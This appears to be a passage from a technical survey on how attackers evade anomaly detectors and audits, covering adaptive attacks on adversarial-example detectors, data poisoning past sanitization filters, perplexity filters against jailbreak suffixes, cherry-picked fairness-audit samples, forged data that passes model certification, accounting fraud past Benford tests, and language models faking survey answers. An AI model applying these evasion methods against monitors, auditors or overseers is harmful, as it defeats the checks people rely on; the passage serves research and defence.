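$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+c\left[\ell(x')+\max\bigl(-\log K(x')-m,\;0\bigr)\right].$$

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original $x$, and $\ell(x')$ falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label. The last term, the penalty, is zero once the altered image has a higher density than half the training images, provided $m$ is set to the median of $-\log K$ over the training data. The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed.

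Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors, although some made the attacker change the image more. The table gives the average distance between original and altered digits:

| Detector | Average distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Extra class for adversarial examples | 2.26 |
| Separate network trained to recognise them | 2.31 |
| Disagreement when parts of the network are switched off at random | 3.68 |
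| Density of features in the last hidden layer | 3.81 |

People begin to notice the alterations to digits at a distance of 3.81, but the alterations to photographs remained invisible. The density detector did not work on photographs even without an adaptive attack, because 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the photographs they came from.

A detector based on principal components, the main directions in which data vary, could separate altered digits from ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this apparent success to the border of each image, where pixels are almost always zero in ordinary digits but the attack had made them slightly positive. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged, and the difference did not appear in photographs.

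The detector that switched off parts of the network at random was the hardest to defeat. It relied on ordinary images keeping their label under these changes and adversarial examples often changing theirs. The first adaptive attack failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the examples. Carlini and Wagner found that their penalty varied too widely for the search to work well. They replaced it with one that favored examples given the same wrong label by many randomly altered copies of the network, and the attack then succeeded 98% of the time. A detector can therefore appear secure only because the adaptive attack used to test it was badly designed.

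The attacker did not always need the detector's exact parameters. In one test, the defender used half the data to train the classifier with an extra class, and the attacker used the other half to train a substitute. Adversarial examples made for the substitute fooled the defender's classifier 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same attack needed against undefended classifiers.

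### Matching a whole batch in every layer

Carlini and Wagner doubted that statistical tests could detect adversarial examples without major changes. A 2021 test by Gao and colleagues made one such change by comparing the features that a neural network computes from the images in its second-to-last layer, instead of the raw pixels. Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* that this test detected three standard attacks perfectly with 30 to 50 adversarial examples.

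They then built an attack for this kind of test, the Statistical Indistinguishability Attack (SIA). It alters a batch of images together so that their features have the same distribution as those of ordinary images. Let $X_0$ be the original batch, $\Delta$ the changes, and $X_g$ a "guide set" of ordinary images that the classifier assigns to the labels the attacker wants. For a network with $N$ layers, SIA minimises

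$$\gamma\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{MMD}_i(X_g,\,X_0+\Delta)+\sum_{j}L\bigl(\hat y(x_j+\Delta_j),\,T_j\bigr).$$

The first sum measures the discrepancy between the altered images and the guide set in each layer. The second measures how far the classifier is from giving each altered image $x_j+\Delta_j$ its target label $T_j$. The weight $\gamma$ determines how much success the attacker gives up to avoid detection.

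Tests on other layers could still detect altered images that matched normal data at only one layer. When Kaya and colleagues matched the second-to-last layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, the test by Gao and colleagues flagged only 1% of batches of 100, but similar tests on most earlier layers flagged between 80% and 100%. Matching the fifth layer instead lowered detection there to 3% but left it at 100% on the fourteenth. When SIA matched all layers, the tests flagged no more than 3% of batches at any layer, and the network gave 97% of the altered images the attacker's chosen label.

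An older attack makes each altered image copy the internal features of a separate, ordinary guide image. Such images can evade detectors that judge one input at a time, but at most layers, tests on batches of 100 still flagged over 60% of them. This is partly because two images with similar features in one layer may have very different features in another. SIA lets an altered image resemble different ordinary images in different layers because it does not tie the image to a single guide.

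SIA still matched normal data imperfectly, and larger batches made the difference easier to detect. The test by Gao and colleagues flagged 78% of batches, with a false-positive rate of 4%, when it used 1,000 adversarial examples to adjust its kernel and another 1,000 for the comparison. The best single-layer test used 1,000 examples and flagged 27% of batches, with a false-positive rate of about 8%. Kaya and colleagues conclude that detectors need more than 1,000 adversarial examples to perform acceptably against SIA, whereas 50 were enough for standard attacks.

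Few defenders could collect such a batch. The tests also assume that either all or none of its images are adversarial, so an attacker who mixed a few altered images with many ordinary ones would weaken the signal further.

Matching the distribution made the attack slower. Making 1,000 examples took 10 minutes on an ordinary graphics processor, compared with 1.5 minutes for a standard attack. Closer matching, at higher values of $\gamma$, also lowered the success rate. With $\gamma=1$, every example succeeded, but the test by Gao and colleagues flagged 20% of batches of 300. With $\gamma=32$, it flagged 6%, and the success rate was 97%. With $\gamma=128$, it flagged 0.3%, but the success rate fell to 58%.

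SIA was also much weaker without access to the network under attack. When Kaya and colleagues made the examples for one network and used them against another of the same design, 46% succeeded. A test on the most revealing layer flagged 84% of batches of 100, up from 3% when the attacker had full access. Training the classifier to resist adversarial examples also helped. Only 42% of the examples then succeeded, and the test by Gao and colleagues flagged 37% of batches of 300.

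SIA targets tests on batches, but it also weakened detectors that examine one image at a time. To catch 95% of standard adversarial examples, the density detector had to flag 40% of ordinary images. To catch the same share of SIA's examples, it had to flag 95% of ordinary images, which is no better than chance. For a detector by Roth and colleagues, which checks how an image's classification responds to noise, the false-positive rate rose from 56% to 88%. For the layer-by-layer detector by Raghuram and colleagues, which was already weak against the standard attack, it rose from 83% to 90%.

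SIA can also hide changes unrelated to fooling a classifier. Engineers test whether a system's incoming data have drifted from its training data. Kaya and colleagues ran such a test on photographs of the Boeing 737 and the Boeing 747. With 100 photographs of each, the test detected the switch from one aircraft to the other every time. After SIA altered the 747 photographs, the test never detected the switch, even with 300 of each.

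### From a detector to a classifier

These experiments show only that particular attacks defeat particular detectors, so a new detector might still do better. Tramèr (2022) gave a general reason to doubt this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proving that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier.

The proof concerns a system that either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every altered image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. A robust classifier without the option to reject has to label every altered image correctly, which seems much harder. Tramèr builds such a classifier from the detector, but it is robust only up to $\varepsilon/2$. Given a possibly altered image $\hat x$, it follows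 these steps:

1. Run the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector gives a label, return that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on $x$ at a distance of 8, and an attacker moves $x$ by up to 4 to get $\hat x$. The search in step 2 always finds an image, because $x$ itself is within 4 of $\hat x$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but $x'$ is also within 4 of $\hat x$, so it is at most 8 from $x$. Within that distance, the detector either rejects an image or labels it correctly. Since it accepted $x'$, it must have labeled $x'$ correctly.

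Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many by choosing the nearest valid message.

Tramèr's classifier is impractical because step 2 must search a vast number of images, and no efficient method is guaranteed to find an acceptable one for a typical neural network. However, the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a classifier far better than any known one therefore deserves suspicion, even if that classifier would be too slow to use.

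He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each one, he estimated the share of images on which it was robust by subtracting its false-positive rate, miss rate and ordinary classification error from 100%. For the detector by Raghuram and colleagues on CIFAR-10, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which leaves a robust share of at least 56% at a distance of 4. That implies a classifier with 56% accuracy at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%. The detector by Miller and colleagues implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a distance where the best one reached 30%.

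In 12 of the 14 cases, the reported results implied a classifier better than the best one known. On digits, Raghuram and colleagues allowed their attacker to move an image farther than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so the attacker could turn one digit into another.

The result doesn't prove that the 12 detectors fail. One of them could have achieved a breakthrough in classification without its designers noticing, though Tramèr considers this unlikely. He also treated the papers' figures as estimates of worst-case performance, although many of the papers had tested only a fixed set of attacks. A detector that reliably catches those attacks may still be useful against attackers who use only those.

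A detector that passes the check may not be secure. The detector by Roth and colleagues, one of the two exceptions, passed because it implied an accuracy of only 66%, while known classifiers reached 79%. SIA still reduced the detector's performance almost to chance.

The proof applies only to changes that can be measured as a distance, which excludes a printed patch that an attacker sticks onto a road sign. It also applies only to decisions about single images, so it sets no limit on tests that pool a large batch. It allows detection to be somewhat easier than classification, because a detector may tolerate changes twice as large as a classifier can. Detectors and classifiers with mathematically guaranteed robustness fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10, the best guaranteed detector was robust on 37% of images to changes of up to 8 in any colour value, on a scale of 255, and the best guaranteed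 classifier was robust on 39% to changes of up to 4.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also add harmful examples to a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. A common defence is to remove outliers before training. The defender computes an anomaly score for each example and discards the highest-scoring ones, perhaps 5% of each class. The defender assumes that poison resembling ordinary data can't do much damage, so effective poison should stand out.

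Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. In the table, $x$ is an example's list of features, $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the averages of the two classes, and $\mu_y$ is the average of the example's own class.

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | $\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert$ |
| Distance along the line between the averages | $\lvert(\mu_+-\mu_-)^\top(x-\mu_y)\rvert$ |
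| Loss | How badly a model trained on all the data fits the example |
| Main directions of the data | The part of $x$ that lies outside those directions |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-nearest example |

The defender calculates all these scores from data that already include the poison. An attacker can exploit this by placing many poisoned examples close together. Each one then has near neighbours, so the last filter accepts it. A tight group also pulls the main directions of the data towards itself and makes the model more likely to fit it, which lowers the group's scores on two other filters.

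The two filters based on class averages are harder to influence, because a small amount of poison barely moves an average. Against these, the attacker looks for the most damaging examples that stay within the filter's threshold. Koh and colleagues proved that grouping poisoned examples need not weaken the attack. For the linear classifiers they studied, copies of just two poisoned examples, one in each class, can achieve any result that many different ones can, provided the filters' limits stay fixed. If the defender deletes exact duplicates, the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

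The researchers added poisoned examples equal to at most 3% of the clean data, and each filter removed 5% of each class. They measured success against whichever filter worked best. Adding about 124 poisoned emails to a clean training set of 4,137 raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24%. For a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, adding about 750 poisoned reviews to 25,000 clean ones raised the error from 12% to 29%.

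Other datasets were more resistant. One of the attacks raised the error on photographs of dogs and fish from 1% to 8%, but it had almost no effect on a classifier that distinguished the digits 1 and 7. Steinhardt and colleagues had already proved that the two filters based on class averages protect the digit classifier against small amounts of poisoned data. Poisoned examples could pass the filters only where they would do little harm. When Koh and colleagues removed the filter that measures distance along the line between the averages, 1% poisoned data raised the error on digits from 0.7% to 4%.

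An outlier filter can protect well when the classes are compact and well separated. Word-count data has thousands of features, which may leave an attacker more room within the region the filter accepts. The filters based on nearest neighbours and on the data's main directions added almost nothing to the defence on any dataset tested.

To represent a worst case, the researchers gave the attacker considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean training data, the training method and the defender's test examples. The classifiers were linear, so the figures don't carry over directly to large neural networks. Each poisoned email was a list of word counts that might not correspond to any grammatical message. A person reading it could notice what the filters missed, but the experiments concerned collections too large for anyone to read.

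### Filters for improbable prompts

Operators of language models can apply the same idea to the prompts that users send. Some attacks add a string of characters, found by automated search, that makes a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The string often looks like gibberish, so a filter can look for text that is hard to predict. The usual score is perplexity. For a prompt of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it is

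$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The operator rejects any prompt whose perplexity lies above a threshold.

How well this works depends on how much text the filter averages. Suppose each ordinary token has a probability of 1 in 20 and each token of an attack string has a probability of 1 in 5,000. A prompt with 20 tokens of each kind has a perplexity of about 316, which is easy to detect. If the same string follows 180 ordinary tokens, the perplexity is only about 35. A filter that scores each stretch of 20 tokens separately would find the string, with a perplexity of 5,000, but it would make many more comparisons, each of which can cause a false alarm.

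Harmless prompts can be improbable too. Computer code, lists of part numbers, misspelled questions and languages that are rare in the model's training data may have high perplexity. If attacks are as rare among prompts as intrusions are among network events, most prompts the filter rejects will be harmless, even at a low false-positive rate. These false alarms would affect different people from those affected by early AI-text detectors, which flagged non-native writers because their wording was too predictable. Fluent text passes a perplexity filter whatever it asks for, because the filter measures how predictable the words are, not how the model would respond.

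## Audits that accept samples and records because they look representative

In an audit, the audited party often supplies the evidence and knows the underlying data far better than the auditor does. For example, a bank that wants to show that its lending model is fair might hand over the records of a few thousand applicants out of several hundred thousand. An authority can then run a representativeness test, which checks whether the sample could be a random draw from the full data. This test is an anomaly detector whose normal data are random samples. A sample passes if it is no more unusual than most random samples, even if the bank chose it to make the model look fair.

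### A lender that picks its own sample

*Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit with three parties. The audited company holds the full data and a model that makes yes-or-no decisions. It gives a sample of the data to an auditor, who measures fairness on that sample alone. A supervisory authority, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full data and check whether the sample was representative. The company is liable if its model is unfair, and also if its sample prevented the auditor from finding that out.

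The auditor measures fairness with the disparate impact ratio. If the model accepts a share $p_0$ of one group and $p_1$ of the other, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{DI}=\frac{\min(p_0,p_1)}{\max(p_0,p_1)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the model accepts both groups equally often. Regulators often require at least 0.8, a benchmark from American federal guidelines on hiring published in 1978. The ratio ignores differences between applicants, such as income or debt, so a low value alone doesn't prove that a lender treats similar people differently.

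Suppose a lender's model accepts 30% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, a ratio of 0.6. The lender submits a sample in which the rates are 36% and 45%, which gives a ratio of 0.8. The authority knows the true rates from the full data and tests both rates together. With $n$ people from each group, its statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{n(0.36-0.30)^2}{0.30\times 0.70}+\frac{n(0.45-0.50)^2}{0.50\times 0.50}.$$

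Each term is the squared distance between the sample's rate and the true rate, measured in standard deviations. For random samples, the sum approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and 95% of values fall below 5.99. With 100 people per group, the sum is 2.7 and the sample passes, but with 1,000 it is 27.1 and the sample fails. A sample with these rates starts to fail at about 220 people per group.

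The same calculation gives the highest ratio that could pass. It is about 0.92 with 100 people per group and 0.69 with 1,000.

The lender might only have to manipulate its choice of sample. If each sample has 100 people drawn at random from each group, about 5% of samples will have a ratio of at least 0.8 by luck, and about 3.5% of all samples will also pass the test. A lender that draws 100 samples has a 97% chance of finding at least one it can submit. With 1,000 people per group, only about one random sample in ten million would reach 0.8, and the test would reject it.

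The authority could improve the test by checking only for a higher ratio, which is what the lender wants. At the same false-positive rate of 5%, this narrower test would catch a ratio of 0.8 once the sample has about 100 people per group, instead of 220. However, an authority that can run either test has the full data, so it can also calculate the true ratio of 0.6 directly. When the authority can recompute a figure, a representativeness test is mainly useful for showing that the lender misled the auditor.

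### The smallest change that reaches the benchmark

In 2020, Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara introduced stealthily biased sampling, a way to construct such samples deliberately. As Lafargue and colleagues explain it, the method gives each person in the full data a probability of entering the sample. It sets these probabilities so that the two groups' acceptance rates are equal on average and the sample's other attributes stay as close as possible to those of the full data. It measures closeness by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far people's attributes would have to move, on average, to turn one dataset into the other.

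Stealthily biased sampling always aims for equal rates, although an auditee only needs a ratio of 0.8. Lafargue and colleagues instead look for the distribution closest to the full data that meets the benchmark:

$$\min_{P}\; d(P,Q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{DI}(P)\ge t.$$

Here $Q$ is the distribution of the full data, $P$ is the distribution the auditee samples from, and $t$ is the ratio the auditee wants. The auditee chooses the distance $d$ based on the tests it expects the authority to use.

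If $d$ is the KL divergence, the solution uses only genuine records and changes how often each one appears. In the lending example, the sample with rates of 36% and 45% includes accepted applicants from the first group 1.2 times as often as a random sample would, and rejected ones 0.91 times as often. For the second group, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1. The mix of ages and incomes does not change among applicants from the same group with the same decision, so checking those attributes within each category would not reveal the change in frequencies.

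If the groups are the same size, the KL divergence is just under 0.01 bits per person, or about 2 bits in a sample of 200 and 19 bits in a sample of 2,000.

Other methods in the study alter the data. One adjusts people's attributes until the model reaches a different decision about them, which can create impossible values, such as an age of −1. Another changes only the recorded group or decision, so it works only if the auditor can't run the model. The most successful method overall replaces some people with other real people from the dataset, choosing the swaps that raise the ratio most for the least change in attributes.

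### Seven tests and the samples that passed them

Lafargue and colleagues tested these methods against an authority with seven representativeness tests. Two use the KL divergence, two the Wasserstein distance and two the maximum mean discrepancy. For each of these six, the authority draws many random samples of the same size, measures how far each is from the full data, and sets the threshold so that 95% of them pass. The seventh is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Some tests compare only groups and decisions, while others include all recorded attributes.

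A sample counted as detected if it failed any one of the seven tests. This rule makes the authority stricter but also raises the false-positive rate. If the tests were independent, about 30% of honest samples would fail at least one. The real figure is probably lower, since all seven tests use the same sample and tend to react to the same chance features.

The researchers trained a neural network on each of seven datasets and then simulated an auditee trying to raise its ratio. For each method, they began with a target ratio of 1 and drew 100 samples. If at least one reached the target and passed all seven tests, they kept the sample with the highest ratio. Otherwise they lowered the target by 0.05 and tried again. The table gives the best result from any method:

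| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Income | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Public health coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | no increase |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

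The full Adult dataset contained 5,000 people, so its samples had 500 or 1,000. The other datasets contained 20,000 people each, so their samples had 2,000 or 4,000.

An undetected sample reached the 0.8 benchmark on only three of the seven datasets, and two of those, on income and travel time, already had ratios close to 0.7. On the other four, the auditee could not reach 0.8 undetected at either sample size, although it could still make a very low ratio on Adult look considerably better.

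The bank data had an initial ratio of 0.35 but were the easiest to manipulate, because only about 1% of cases were positive. Suppose the positive rates in two equally large groups are 1.48% and 0.52%. A random sample of 1,000 people per group would contain about 15 positive cases from one group and 5 from the other. A sample with 8 from each has a ratio of 1 and still passes, because its chi-squared statistic is 4.7, below the cutoff of 5.99. With 2,000 people per group and 16 positive cases from each, the statistic rises to 9.4 and the sample fails. Because the ratio depends on the few positive cases, the total number of people in a sample can make an audit look more reliable than it is.

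These results describe the most successful samples from a long search by an auditee who knew the authority's tests and could run them in advance. Lafargue and colleagues consider that knowledge a reasonable legal assumption. A test's 5% false-positive rate applies to a single random sample, so it doesn't limit how often an auditee can succeed by discarding samples that fail and submitting one that passes. An auditor can prevent this by drawing the sample itself.

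Stealthily biased sampling did less well in the same audit. Lafargue and colleagues used it to draw 10,000 samples from Adult. Only five passed all seven tests, and the best of those had a ratio of 0.47. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfavourable to the method, because its designers did not intend it to trade a lower ratio for a lower risk of detection.

Using several kinds of test did limit the auditee. On the employment, health coverage and fraud data, the methods that invented attributes or altered recorded decisions could not raise the ratio undetected, mainly because the KL divergence tests rejected every sample. This divergence is infinite when a sample contains a record that never occurs in the full data. Methods that reused genuine records avoided this problem.

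Lafargue and colleagues also audited classifiers that labeled images of celebrities as attractive or not, comparing people with and without heavy makeup. The ratio in the full data was about 0.35. The authority compared images by the features that a neural network computes from them, because raw pixels represent an image's meaning poorly. With 10% samples, the highest undetected ratio was at least 0.95 in 14 of 18 combinations of attack and test. With 20% samples, it was between 0.4 and 0.7 in all 18, so doubling the sample restricted the auditee considerably, as it had with the census and bank data.

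### Passing an audit by learning its answers

A representative sample can still give a false result if the company sees it before finalising the model. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, studied this problem in cryptographic model certification, which lets a company prove a claim about a model while keeping the model secret. The company first publishes a commitment, which hides the model but prevents the company from changing it. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model has, for example, 95% accuracy on the audit data, without revealing anything else about the model. Customers can later verify that their answers come from the same model.

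The proof covers only the audit data. A company that sees those data before committing to a model can produce one that answers the audit cases correctly and behaves differently on everything else. Luck and colleagues did this by forging the training data. They included the audit cases with correct answers and surrounded them with slightly altered cases whose answers served the company's aim. The company could then truthfully prove that it had followed an approved training procedure, because only the data were forged.

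In effect, the company poisons its own model, and it controls every training example. The audit sample can still be random, so it would pass a representativeness test.

Luck and colleagues proved that the method works for decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. If an insurer that wants to reject claims trains a tree until it fits every forged example, the tree gives the right answer on all the audit cases and can approve a claim only if it is extremely close to one of them. In one experiment, a model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on new data from the same distribution. The researchers also built models that treated men and women almost equally on the audit data and almost as differently as possible on other data.

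Neural networks were harder to control. Luck and colleagues trained one to predict employment from census records, and over ten runs it averaged 88.8% accuracy on the audit data and 69.8% on other data. The 19-point gap is far too large to be sampling error. With 500 audit cases, for instance, a model with a true accuracy of 69.8% would typically score within about two points of that.

An auditor might compare the training data with the audit data to detect the forgery, but the company can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two sets look alike. Luck and colleagues tested individual features with Welch's *t*-test, which compares averages, and Levene's test, which compares variances. At a significance level of 5%, these tests should flag about 5% of honest comparisons, but they flagged none of the forged ones. Luck and colleagues don't say whether the forged datasets in this experiment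 included those used to train the neural network.

The forged data resembled the audit data more closely than honest data would. In one of the two employment categories, the average *t*-statistic for age was 0.0033, compared with 0.65 for honest data. Honest sampling would produce a value that close to zero only about once in 380 comparisons. An auditor could therefore flag suspiciously good matches, much as the typicality test flags unusually high likelihoods. The company could respond by making the match less exact, but Luck and colleagues note that this would increase its risk of failing the audit.

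A related attack does not require knowledge of the audit data. Some companies train models with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one person's record can affect the result. They choose the amount of noise assuming that each person appears once. If a company copies someone's record many times, the same noise hides that person much less well. A proof that the company followed the training procedure would still be valid, but the model would not provide the level of privacy stated in its certificate.

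Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable to forged data. Several of the papers did not specify when the company would see the audit data, but suggested using public datasets, which a company could study beforehand. A scheme can be vulnerable even when its cryptography works as designed, because its proofs cover only the audited dataset.

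The remedy is to make the company commit to its model before the auditor draws the audit data. Suppose the company claims an error rate of at most $t$. The auditor tests the committed model on $n$ fresh cases and accepts it if the measured error is at most $t+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small margin. A model whose true error exceeds $t+2\delta$ then passes with probability at most

$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}.$$

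With 10,000 cases, the chance that the audit's estimate is off by more than 2 percentage points is less than one in a thousand. This guarantee holds however the company trained its model, provided that the audit cases are drawn independently from the distribution the model will face in use. But once the company has seen the cases, the auditor can't safely use them to test a new model.

### What Benford's law can miss

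Auditors often cannot check every record in a company's accounts individually. Each transaction produces a journal entry with details such as the date, the amount and the account. *Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) describes the software that auditors use to search these entries. Some programs apply fixed rules, such as flagging entries made outside office hours. Others use autoencoders or statistical regularities, including Benford's law.

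Benford's law, named after Frank Benford's paper of 1938, gives the expected share of numbers that begin with each digit $d$:

$$P(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac1d\right).$$

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of the numbers should begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. The law holds when amounts are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a range such as 10 to 10,000. On that scale, the numbers from 100 to 200 take up 30.1% of the distance from 100 to 1,000, while those from 900 to 1,000 take up 4.6%. Many sets of invoices come close to this pattern because their amounts range from very small to very large.

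Suppose a manager can approve invoices below 5,000 euros on his own. He adds 50 false invoices for 4,900 euros each to 950 honest ones whose first digits follow Benford's law exactly. About 142 of the 1,000 invoices now begin with 4, instead of the expected 97. A chi-squared test over all nine digits gives 23.3, above the 5% cutoff of 15.5, so the auditor has a reason to look at the invoices that begin with 4.

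The manager could avoid this by spreading the false amounts evenly on a logarithmic scale between 500 and 5,000 euros, so that they also follow Benford's law. The average false invoice would then fall to about 1,950 euros, and he would need about 125 invoices instead of 50 to steal the same 245,000 euros. Having to match the expected digits doesn't prevent the fraud, but it makes the fraud slower and creates more documents that someone might question.

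Some frauds pass a Benford's law test even when nobody has tried to match the expected digits. If a company's sales figures follow the law and it increases every figure by 10%, the digits still follow the law, because all the amounts move by the same distance on a logarithmic scale. The test also doesn't show who received the money or whether the company received anything in return. Ten false invoices for 4,900 euros each, in a set of 10,000 invoices, would add less than 0.1 to the chi-squared statistic.

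Honest accounts can also fail a first-digit test. A company that sells a subscription for 40 euros will have far too many amounts beginning with 4, and one whose prices all lie between 20 and 60 euros will have none beginning with 1. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate. Passing rules out only frauds that would noticeably change the digits.

### Journal entries from a neural network

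Benford's law covers a single feature of the amounts. A perpetrator may also have to match the way amounts, accounts and kinds of transaction occur together. Schreyer and colleagues proposed matching these patterns with an adversarial autoencoder, in which a second network pushes the autoencoder's compressed codes towards a distribution chosen in advance. New codes drawn from this distribution then decode into plausible entries.

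One such network was trained on a year of real accounting data, containing 307,457 items with eight attributes each. It compressed every item to two numbers, arranged in a grid of 25 clusters. The clusters corresponded to business processes such as supplier invoices, automated payments and movements of materials, and moving within a cluster changed details such as the amount. The second network also estimated how closely each point resembled regular entries, which could help a perpetrator avoid unusual combinations.

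The paper gives two examples of how an employee might use these entries. In one, an invoice for \$47,632.45 exceeds an approval limit of \$25,000. The employee replaces it with five entries, each between \$2,381.62 and \$19,052.98, that add up to the original amount. Each entry is below the limit, so a rule that checks entries one at a time would pass them all.

An auditor could still notice the replacement. The five entries have identical displayed attributes apart from the amount, and the amounts are 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the original invoice, to the nearest cent. Grouping similar entries and adding them up could reveal both the total and the round percentages.

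The other example starts with a payment of \$8,920 to an account the company rarely uses. A detector might flag the payment because few others resemble it. The employee adds 15 generated payments of varying amounts to the same account so that the original no longer looks isolated. Koh and colleagues got poisoned examples past a nearest-neighbour filter in the same way, by grouping them together.

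Auditors usually also check that the entries they receive add up to the published accounts. This catches entries that someone added or removed only in the auditor's copy. But in the scenario Schreyer and colleagues describe, the employee posts the false entries in the live accounting system, so the published totals can include them. The employee still has to account for money that supposedly left the company, and an auditor could check with the bank whether it did.

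Schreyer and colleagues call their results initial evidence. They report no detection rates for the generated entries, so their examples illustrate a possible attack but don't show how often it would succeed. A useful test would be to mix generated entries into real accounts, run the auditors' software at a fixed false-positive rate, and compare how often it flags the generated entries with how often it flags false entries made up by a person.

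### Survey answers that pass quality checks

Companies that run online surveys also accept records because they look ordinary. They rarely see who is answering, so they screen each questionnaire with automated checks. A company might instruct respondents to choose a particular answer to one question, to check that they are reading. Other checks reject contradictory answers or questionnaires completed too quickly.

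These checks measure attention and consistency, so they catch careless people and simple programs that click at random. A language model can pass them by following the instruction, keeping its answers consistent with an invented biography and waiting a plausible time before submitting them. An attacker can also tell the model to support a particular candidate.

A few false records can change the result of a close poll. Suppose that 765 of 1,500 real respondents support one candidate and 735 support the other. An attacker who adds 31 false supporters of the second candidate, only 2% of all records, puts her ahead by one. The first candidate's share falls by about one percentage point, from 51% to just under 50%. This drop is smaller than the poll's standard error of 1.3 points, so comparing the result with an earlier poll would not reveal the change.

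The original lead was also too small to be reliable, so reversing it would not mislead a careful reader much. To lower the first candidate's share to 46%, the attacker would need 163 false records, or about 10% of the total. A two-sample test would be more likely to detect this larger group if the false answers varied less than those of real people. The attacker could reduce that risk by giving the invented respondents a realistic mix of ages, regions and opinions on everything except the choice of candidate.

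## Why deceiving a human reviewer is a different task

Many organisations use both software and people to check records, and a false record that passes one check may fail the other. Suppose a company with 30 office staff checks its invoices in two ways. Software compares each invoice's amount, supplier and account with past invoices, and tests the first digits of all the amounts together. An accountant reads the invoices one at a time and asks whether each purchase makes sense. The result depends on what is wrong with the invoice:

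| False invoice | Accountant | Software |
|---|---|---|
| One of 50 for 4,900 euros each, all for believable repairs | Accepts | Flags |
| Snow clearing in July, at the usual price from the usual supplier | Questions | Passes |
| Consulting that never took place, at the usual price and with a believable description | Accepts | Passes |
| Stationery for 4.9 million euros | Questions | Flags |

A set of repair invoices may be suspicious only as a group, because too many of the amounts begin with 4. An invoice for snow clearing in July may be normal in every feature that the software checks but make no sense to a human reviewer. A consulting invoice may pass both the software's check and the reviewer's, because neither establishes whether the work took place.

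Total variation distance (TV) sets an upper limit on detection by people as well as software. But a TV calculated only from amounts, suppliers and accounts doesn't limit the accountant, who also knows other facts, such as when it snowed.

### Cues that only people or only software can use

People can often spot text that contradicts itself or describes something impossible. Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023), in *Real or Fake Text?*, asked students to find where a passage changed from human writing to language model output, usually from a version of GPT-2. The students read up to ten sentences, one at a time, and stopped at the first one they thought a machine had written. They chose exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

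Recipes were easier than news articles or stories, and students more often gave a lack of common sense as their reason. A recipe might add cream that was not among the ingredients, or whisk the eggs before cracking them.

Readers have to pay attention to notice errors in a passage. In some rounds, the passage switched to a different news article, which should have been obvious, but students averaged only 2.75 points out of 5, compared with 2.08 over the whole study. One group improved with practice, but its members had received a detailed guide and also earned course credit based on their scores, so it is unclear from the study which of these helped.

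Software can respond to details that no reader would see. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a neural network to detect machine-written Czech. It correctly classified 71.6% of essays by native-speaking pupils as human-written, but only 52.4% of those by non-native speakers. The native speakers' essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces on the page. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the network classified only 42.4% of these essays as human-written. None of its training texts contained non-breaking spaces, so the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate rare characters with human writing.

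### Why removing rare words fooled people

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule chooses one. If the rule chooses at random according to these probabilities, it sometimes picks a word that makes no sense, because there are thousands of such words, even though each is unlikely. Top-k sampling avoids most of these mistakes by choosing only from the $k$ most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the most likely tokens up to a set share of the total probability, so the number of choices varies from one position to the next.

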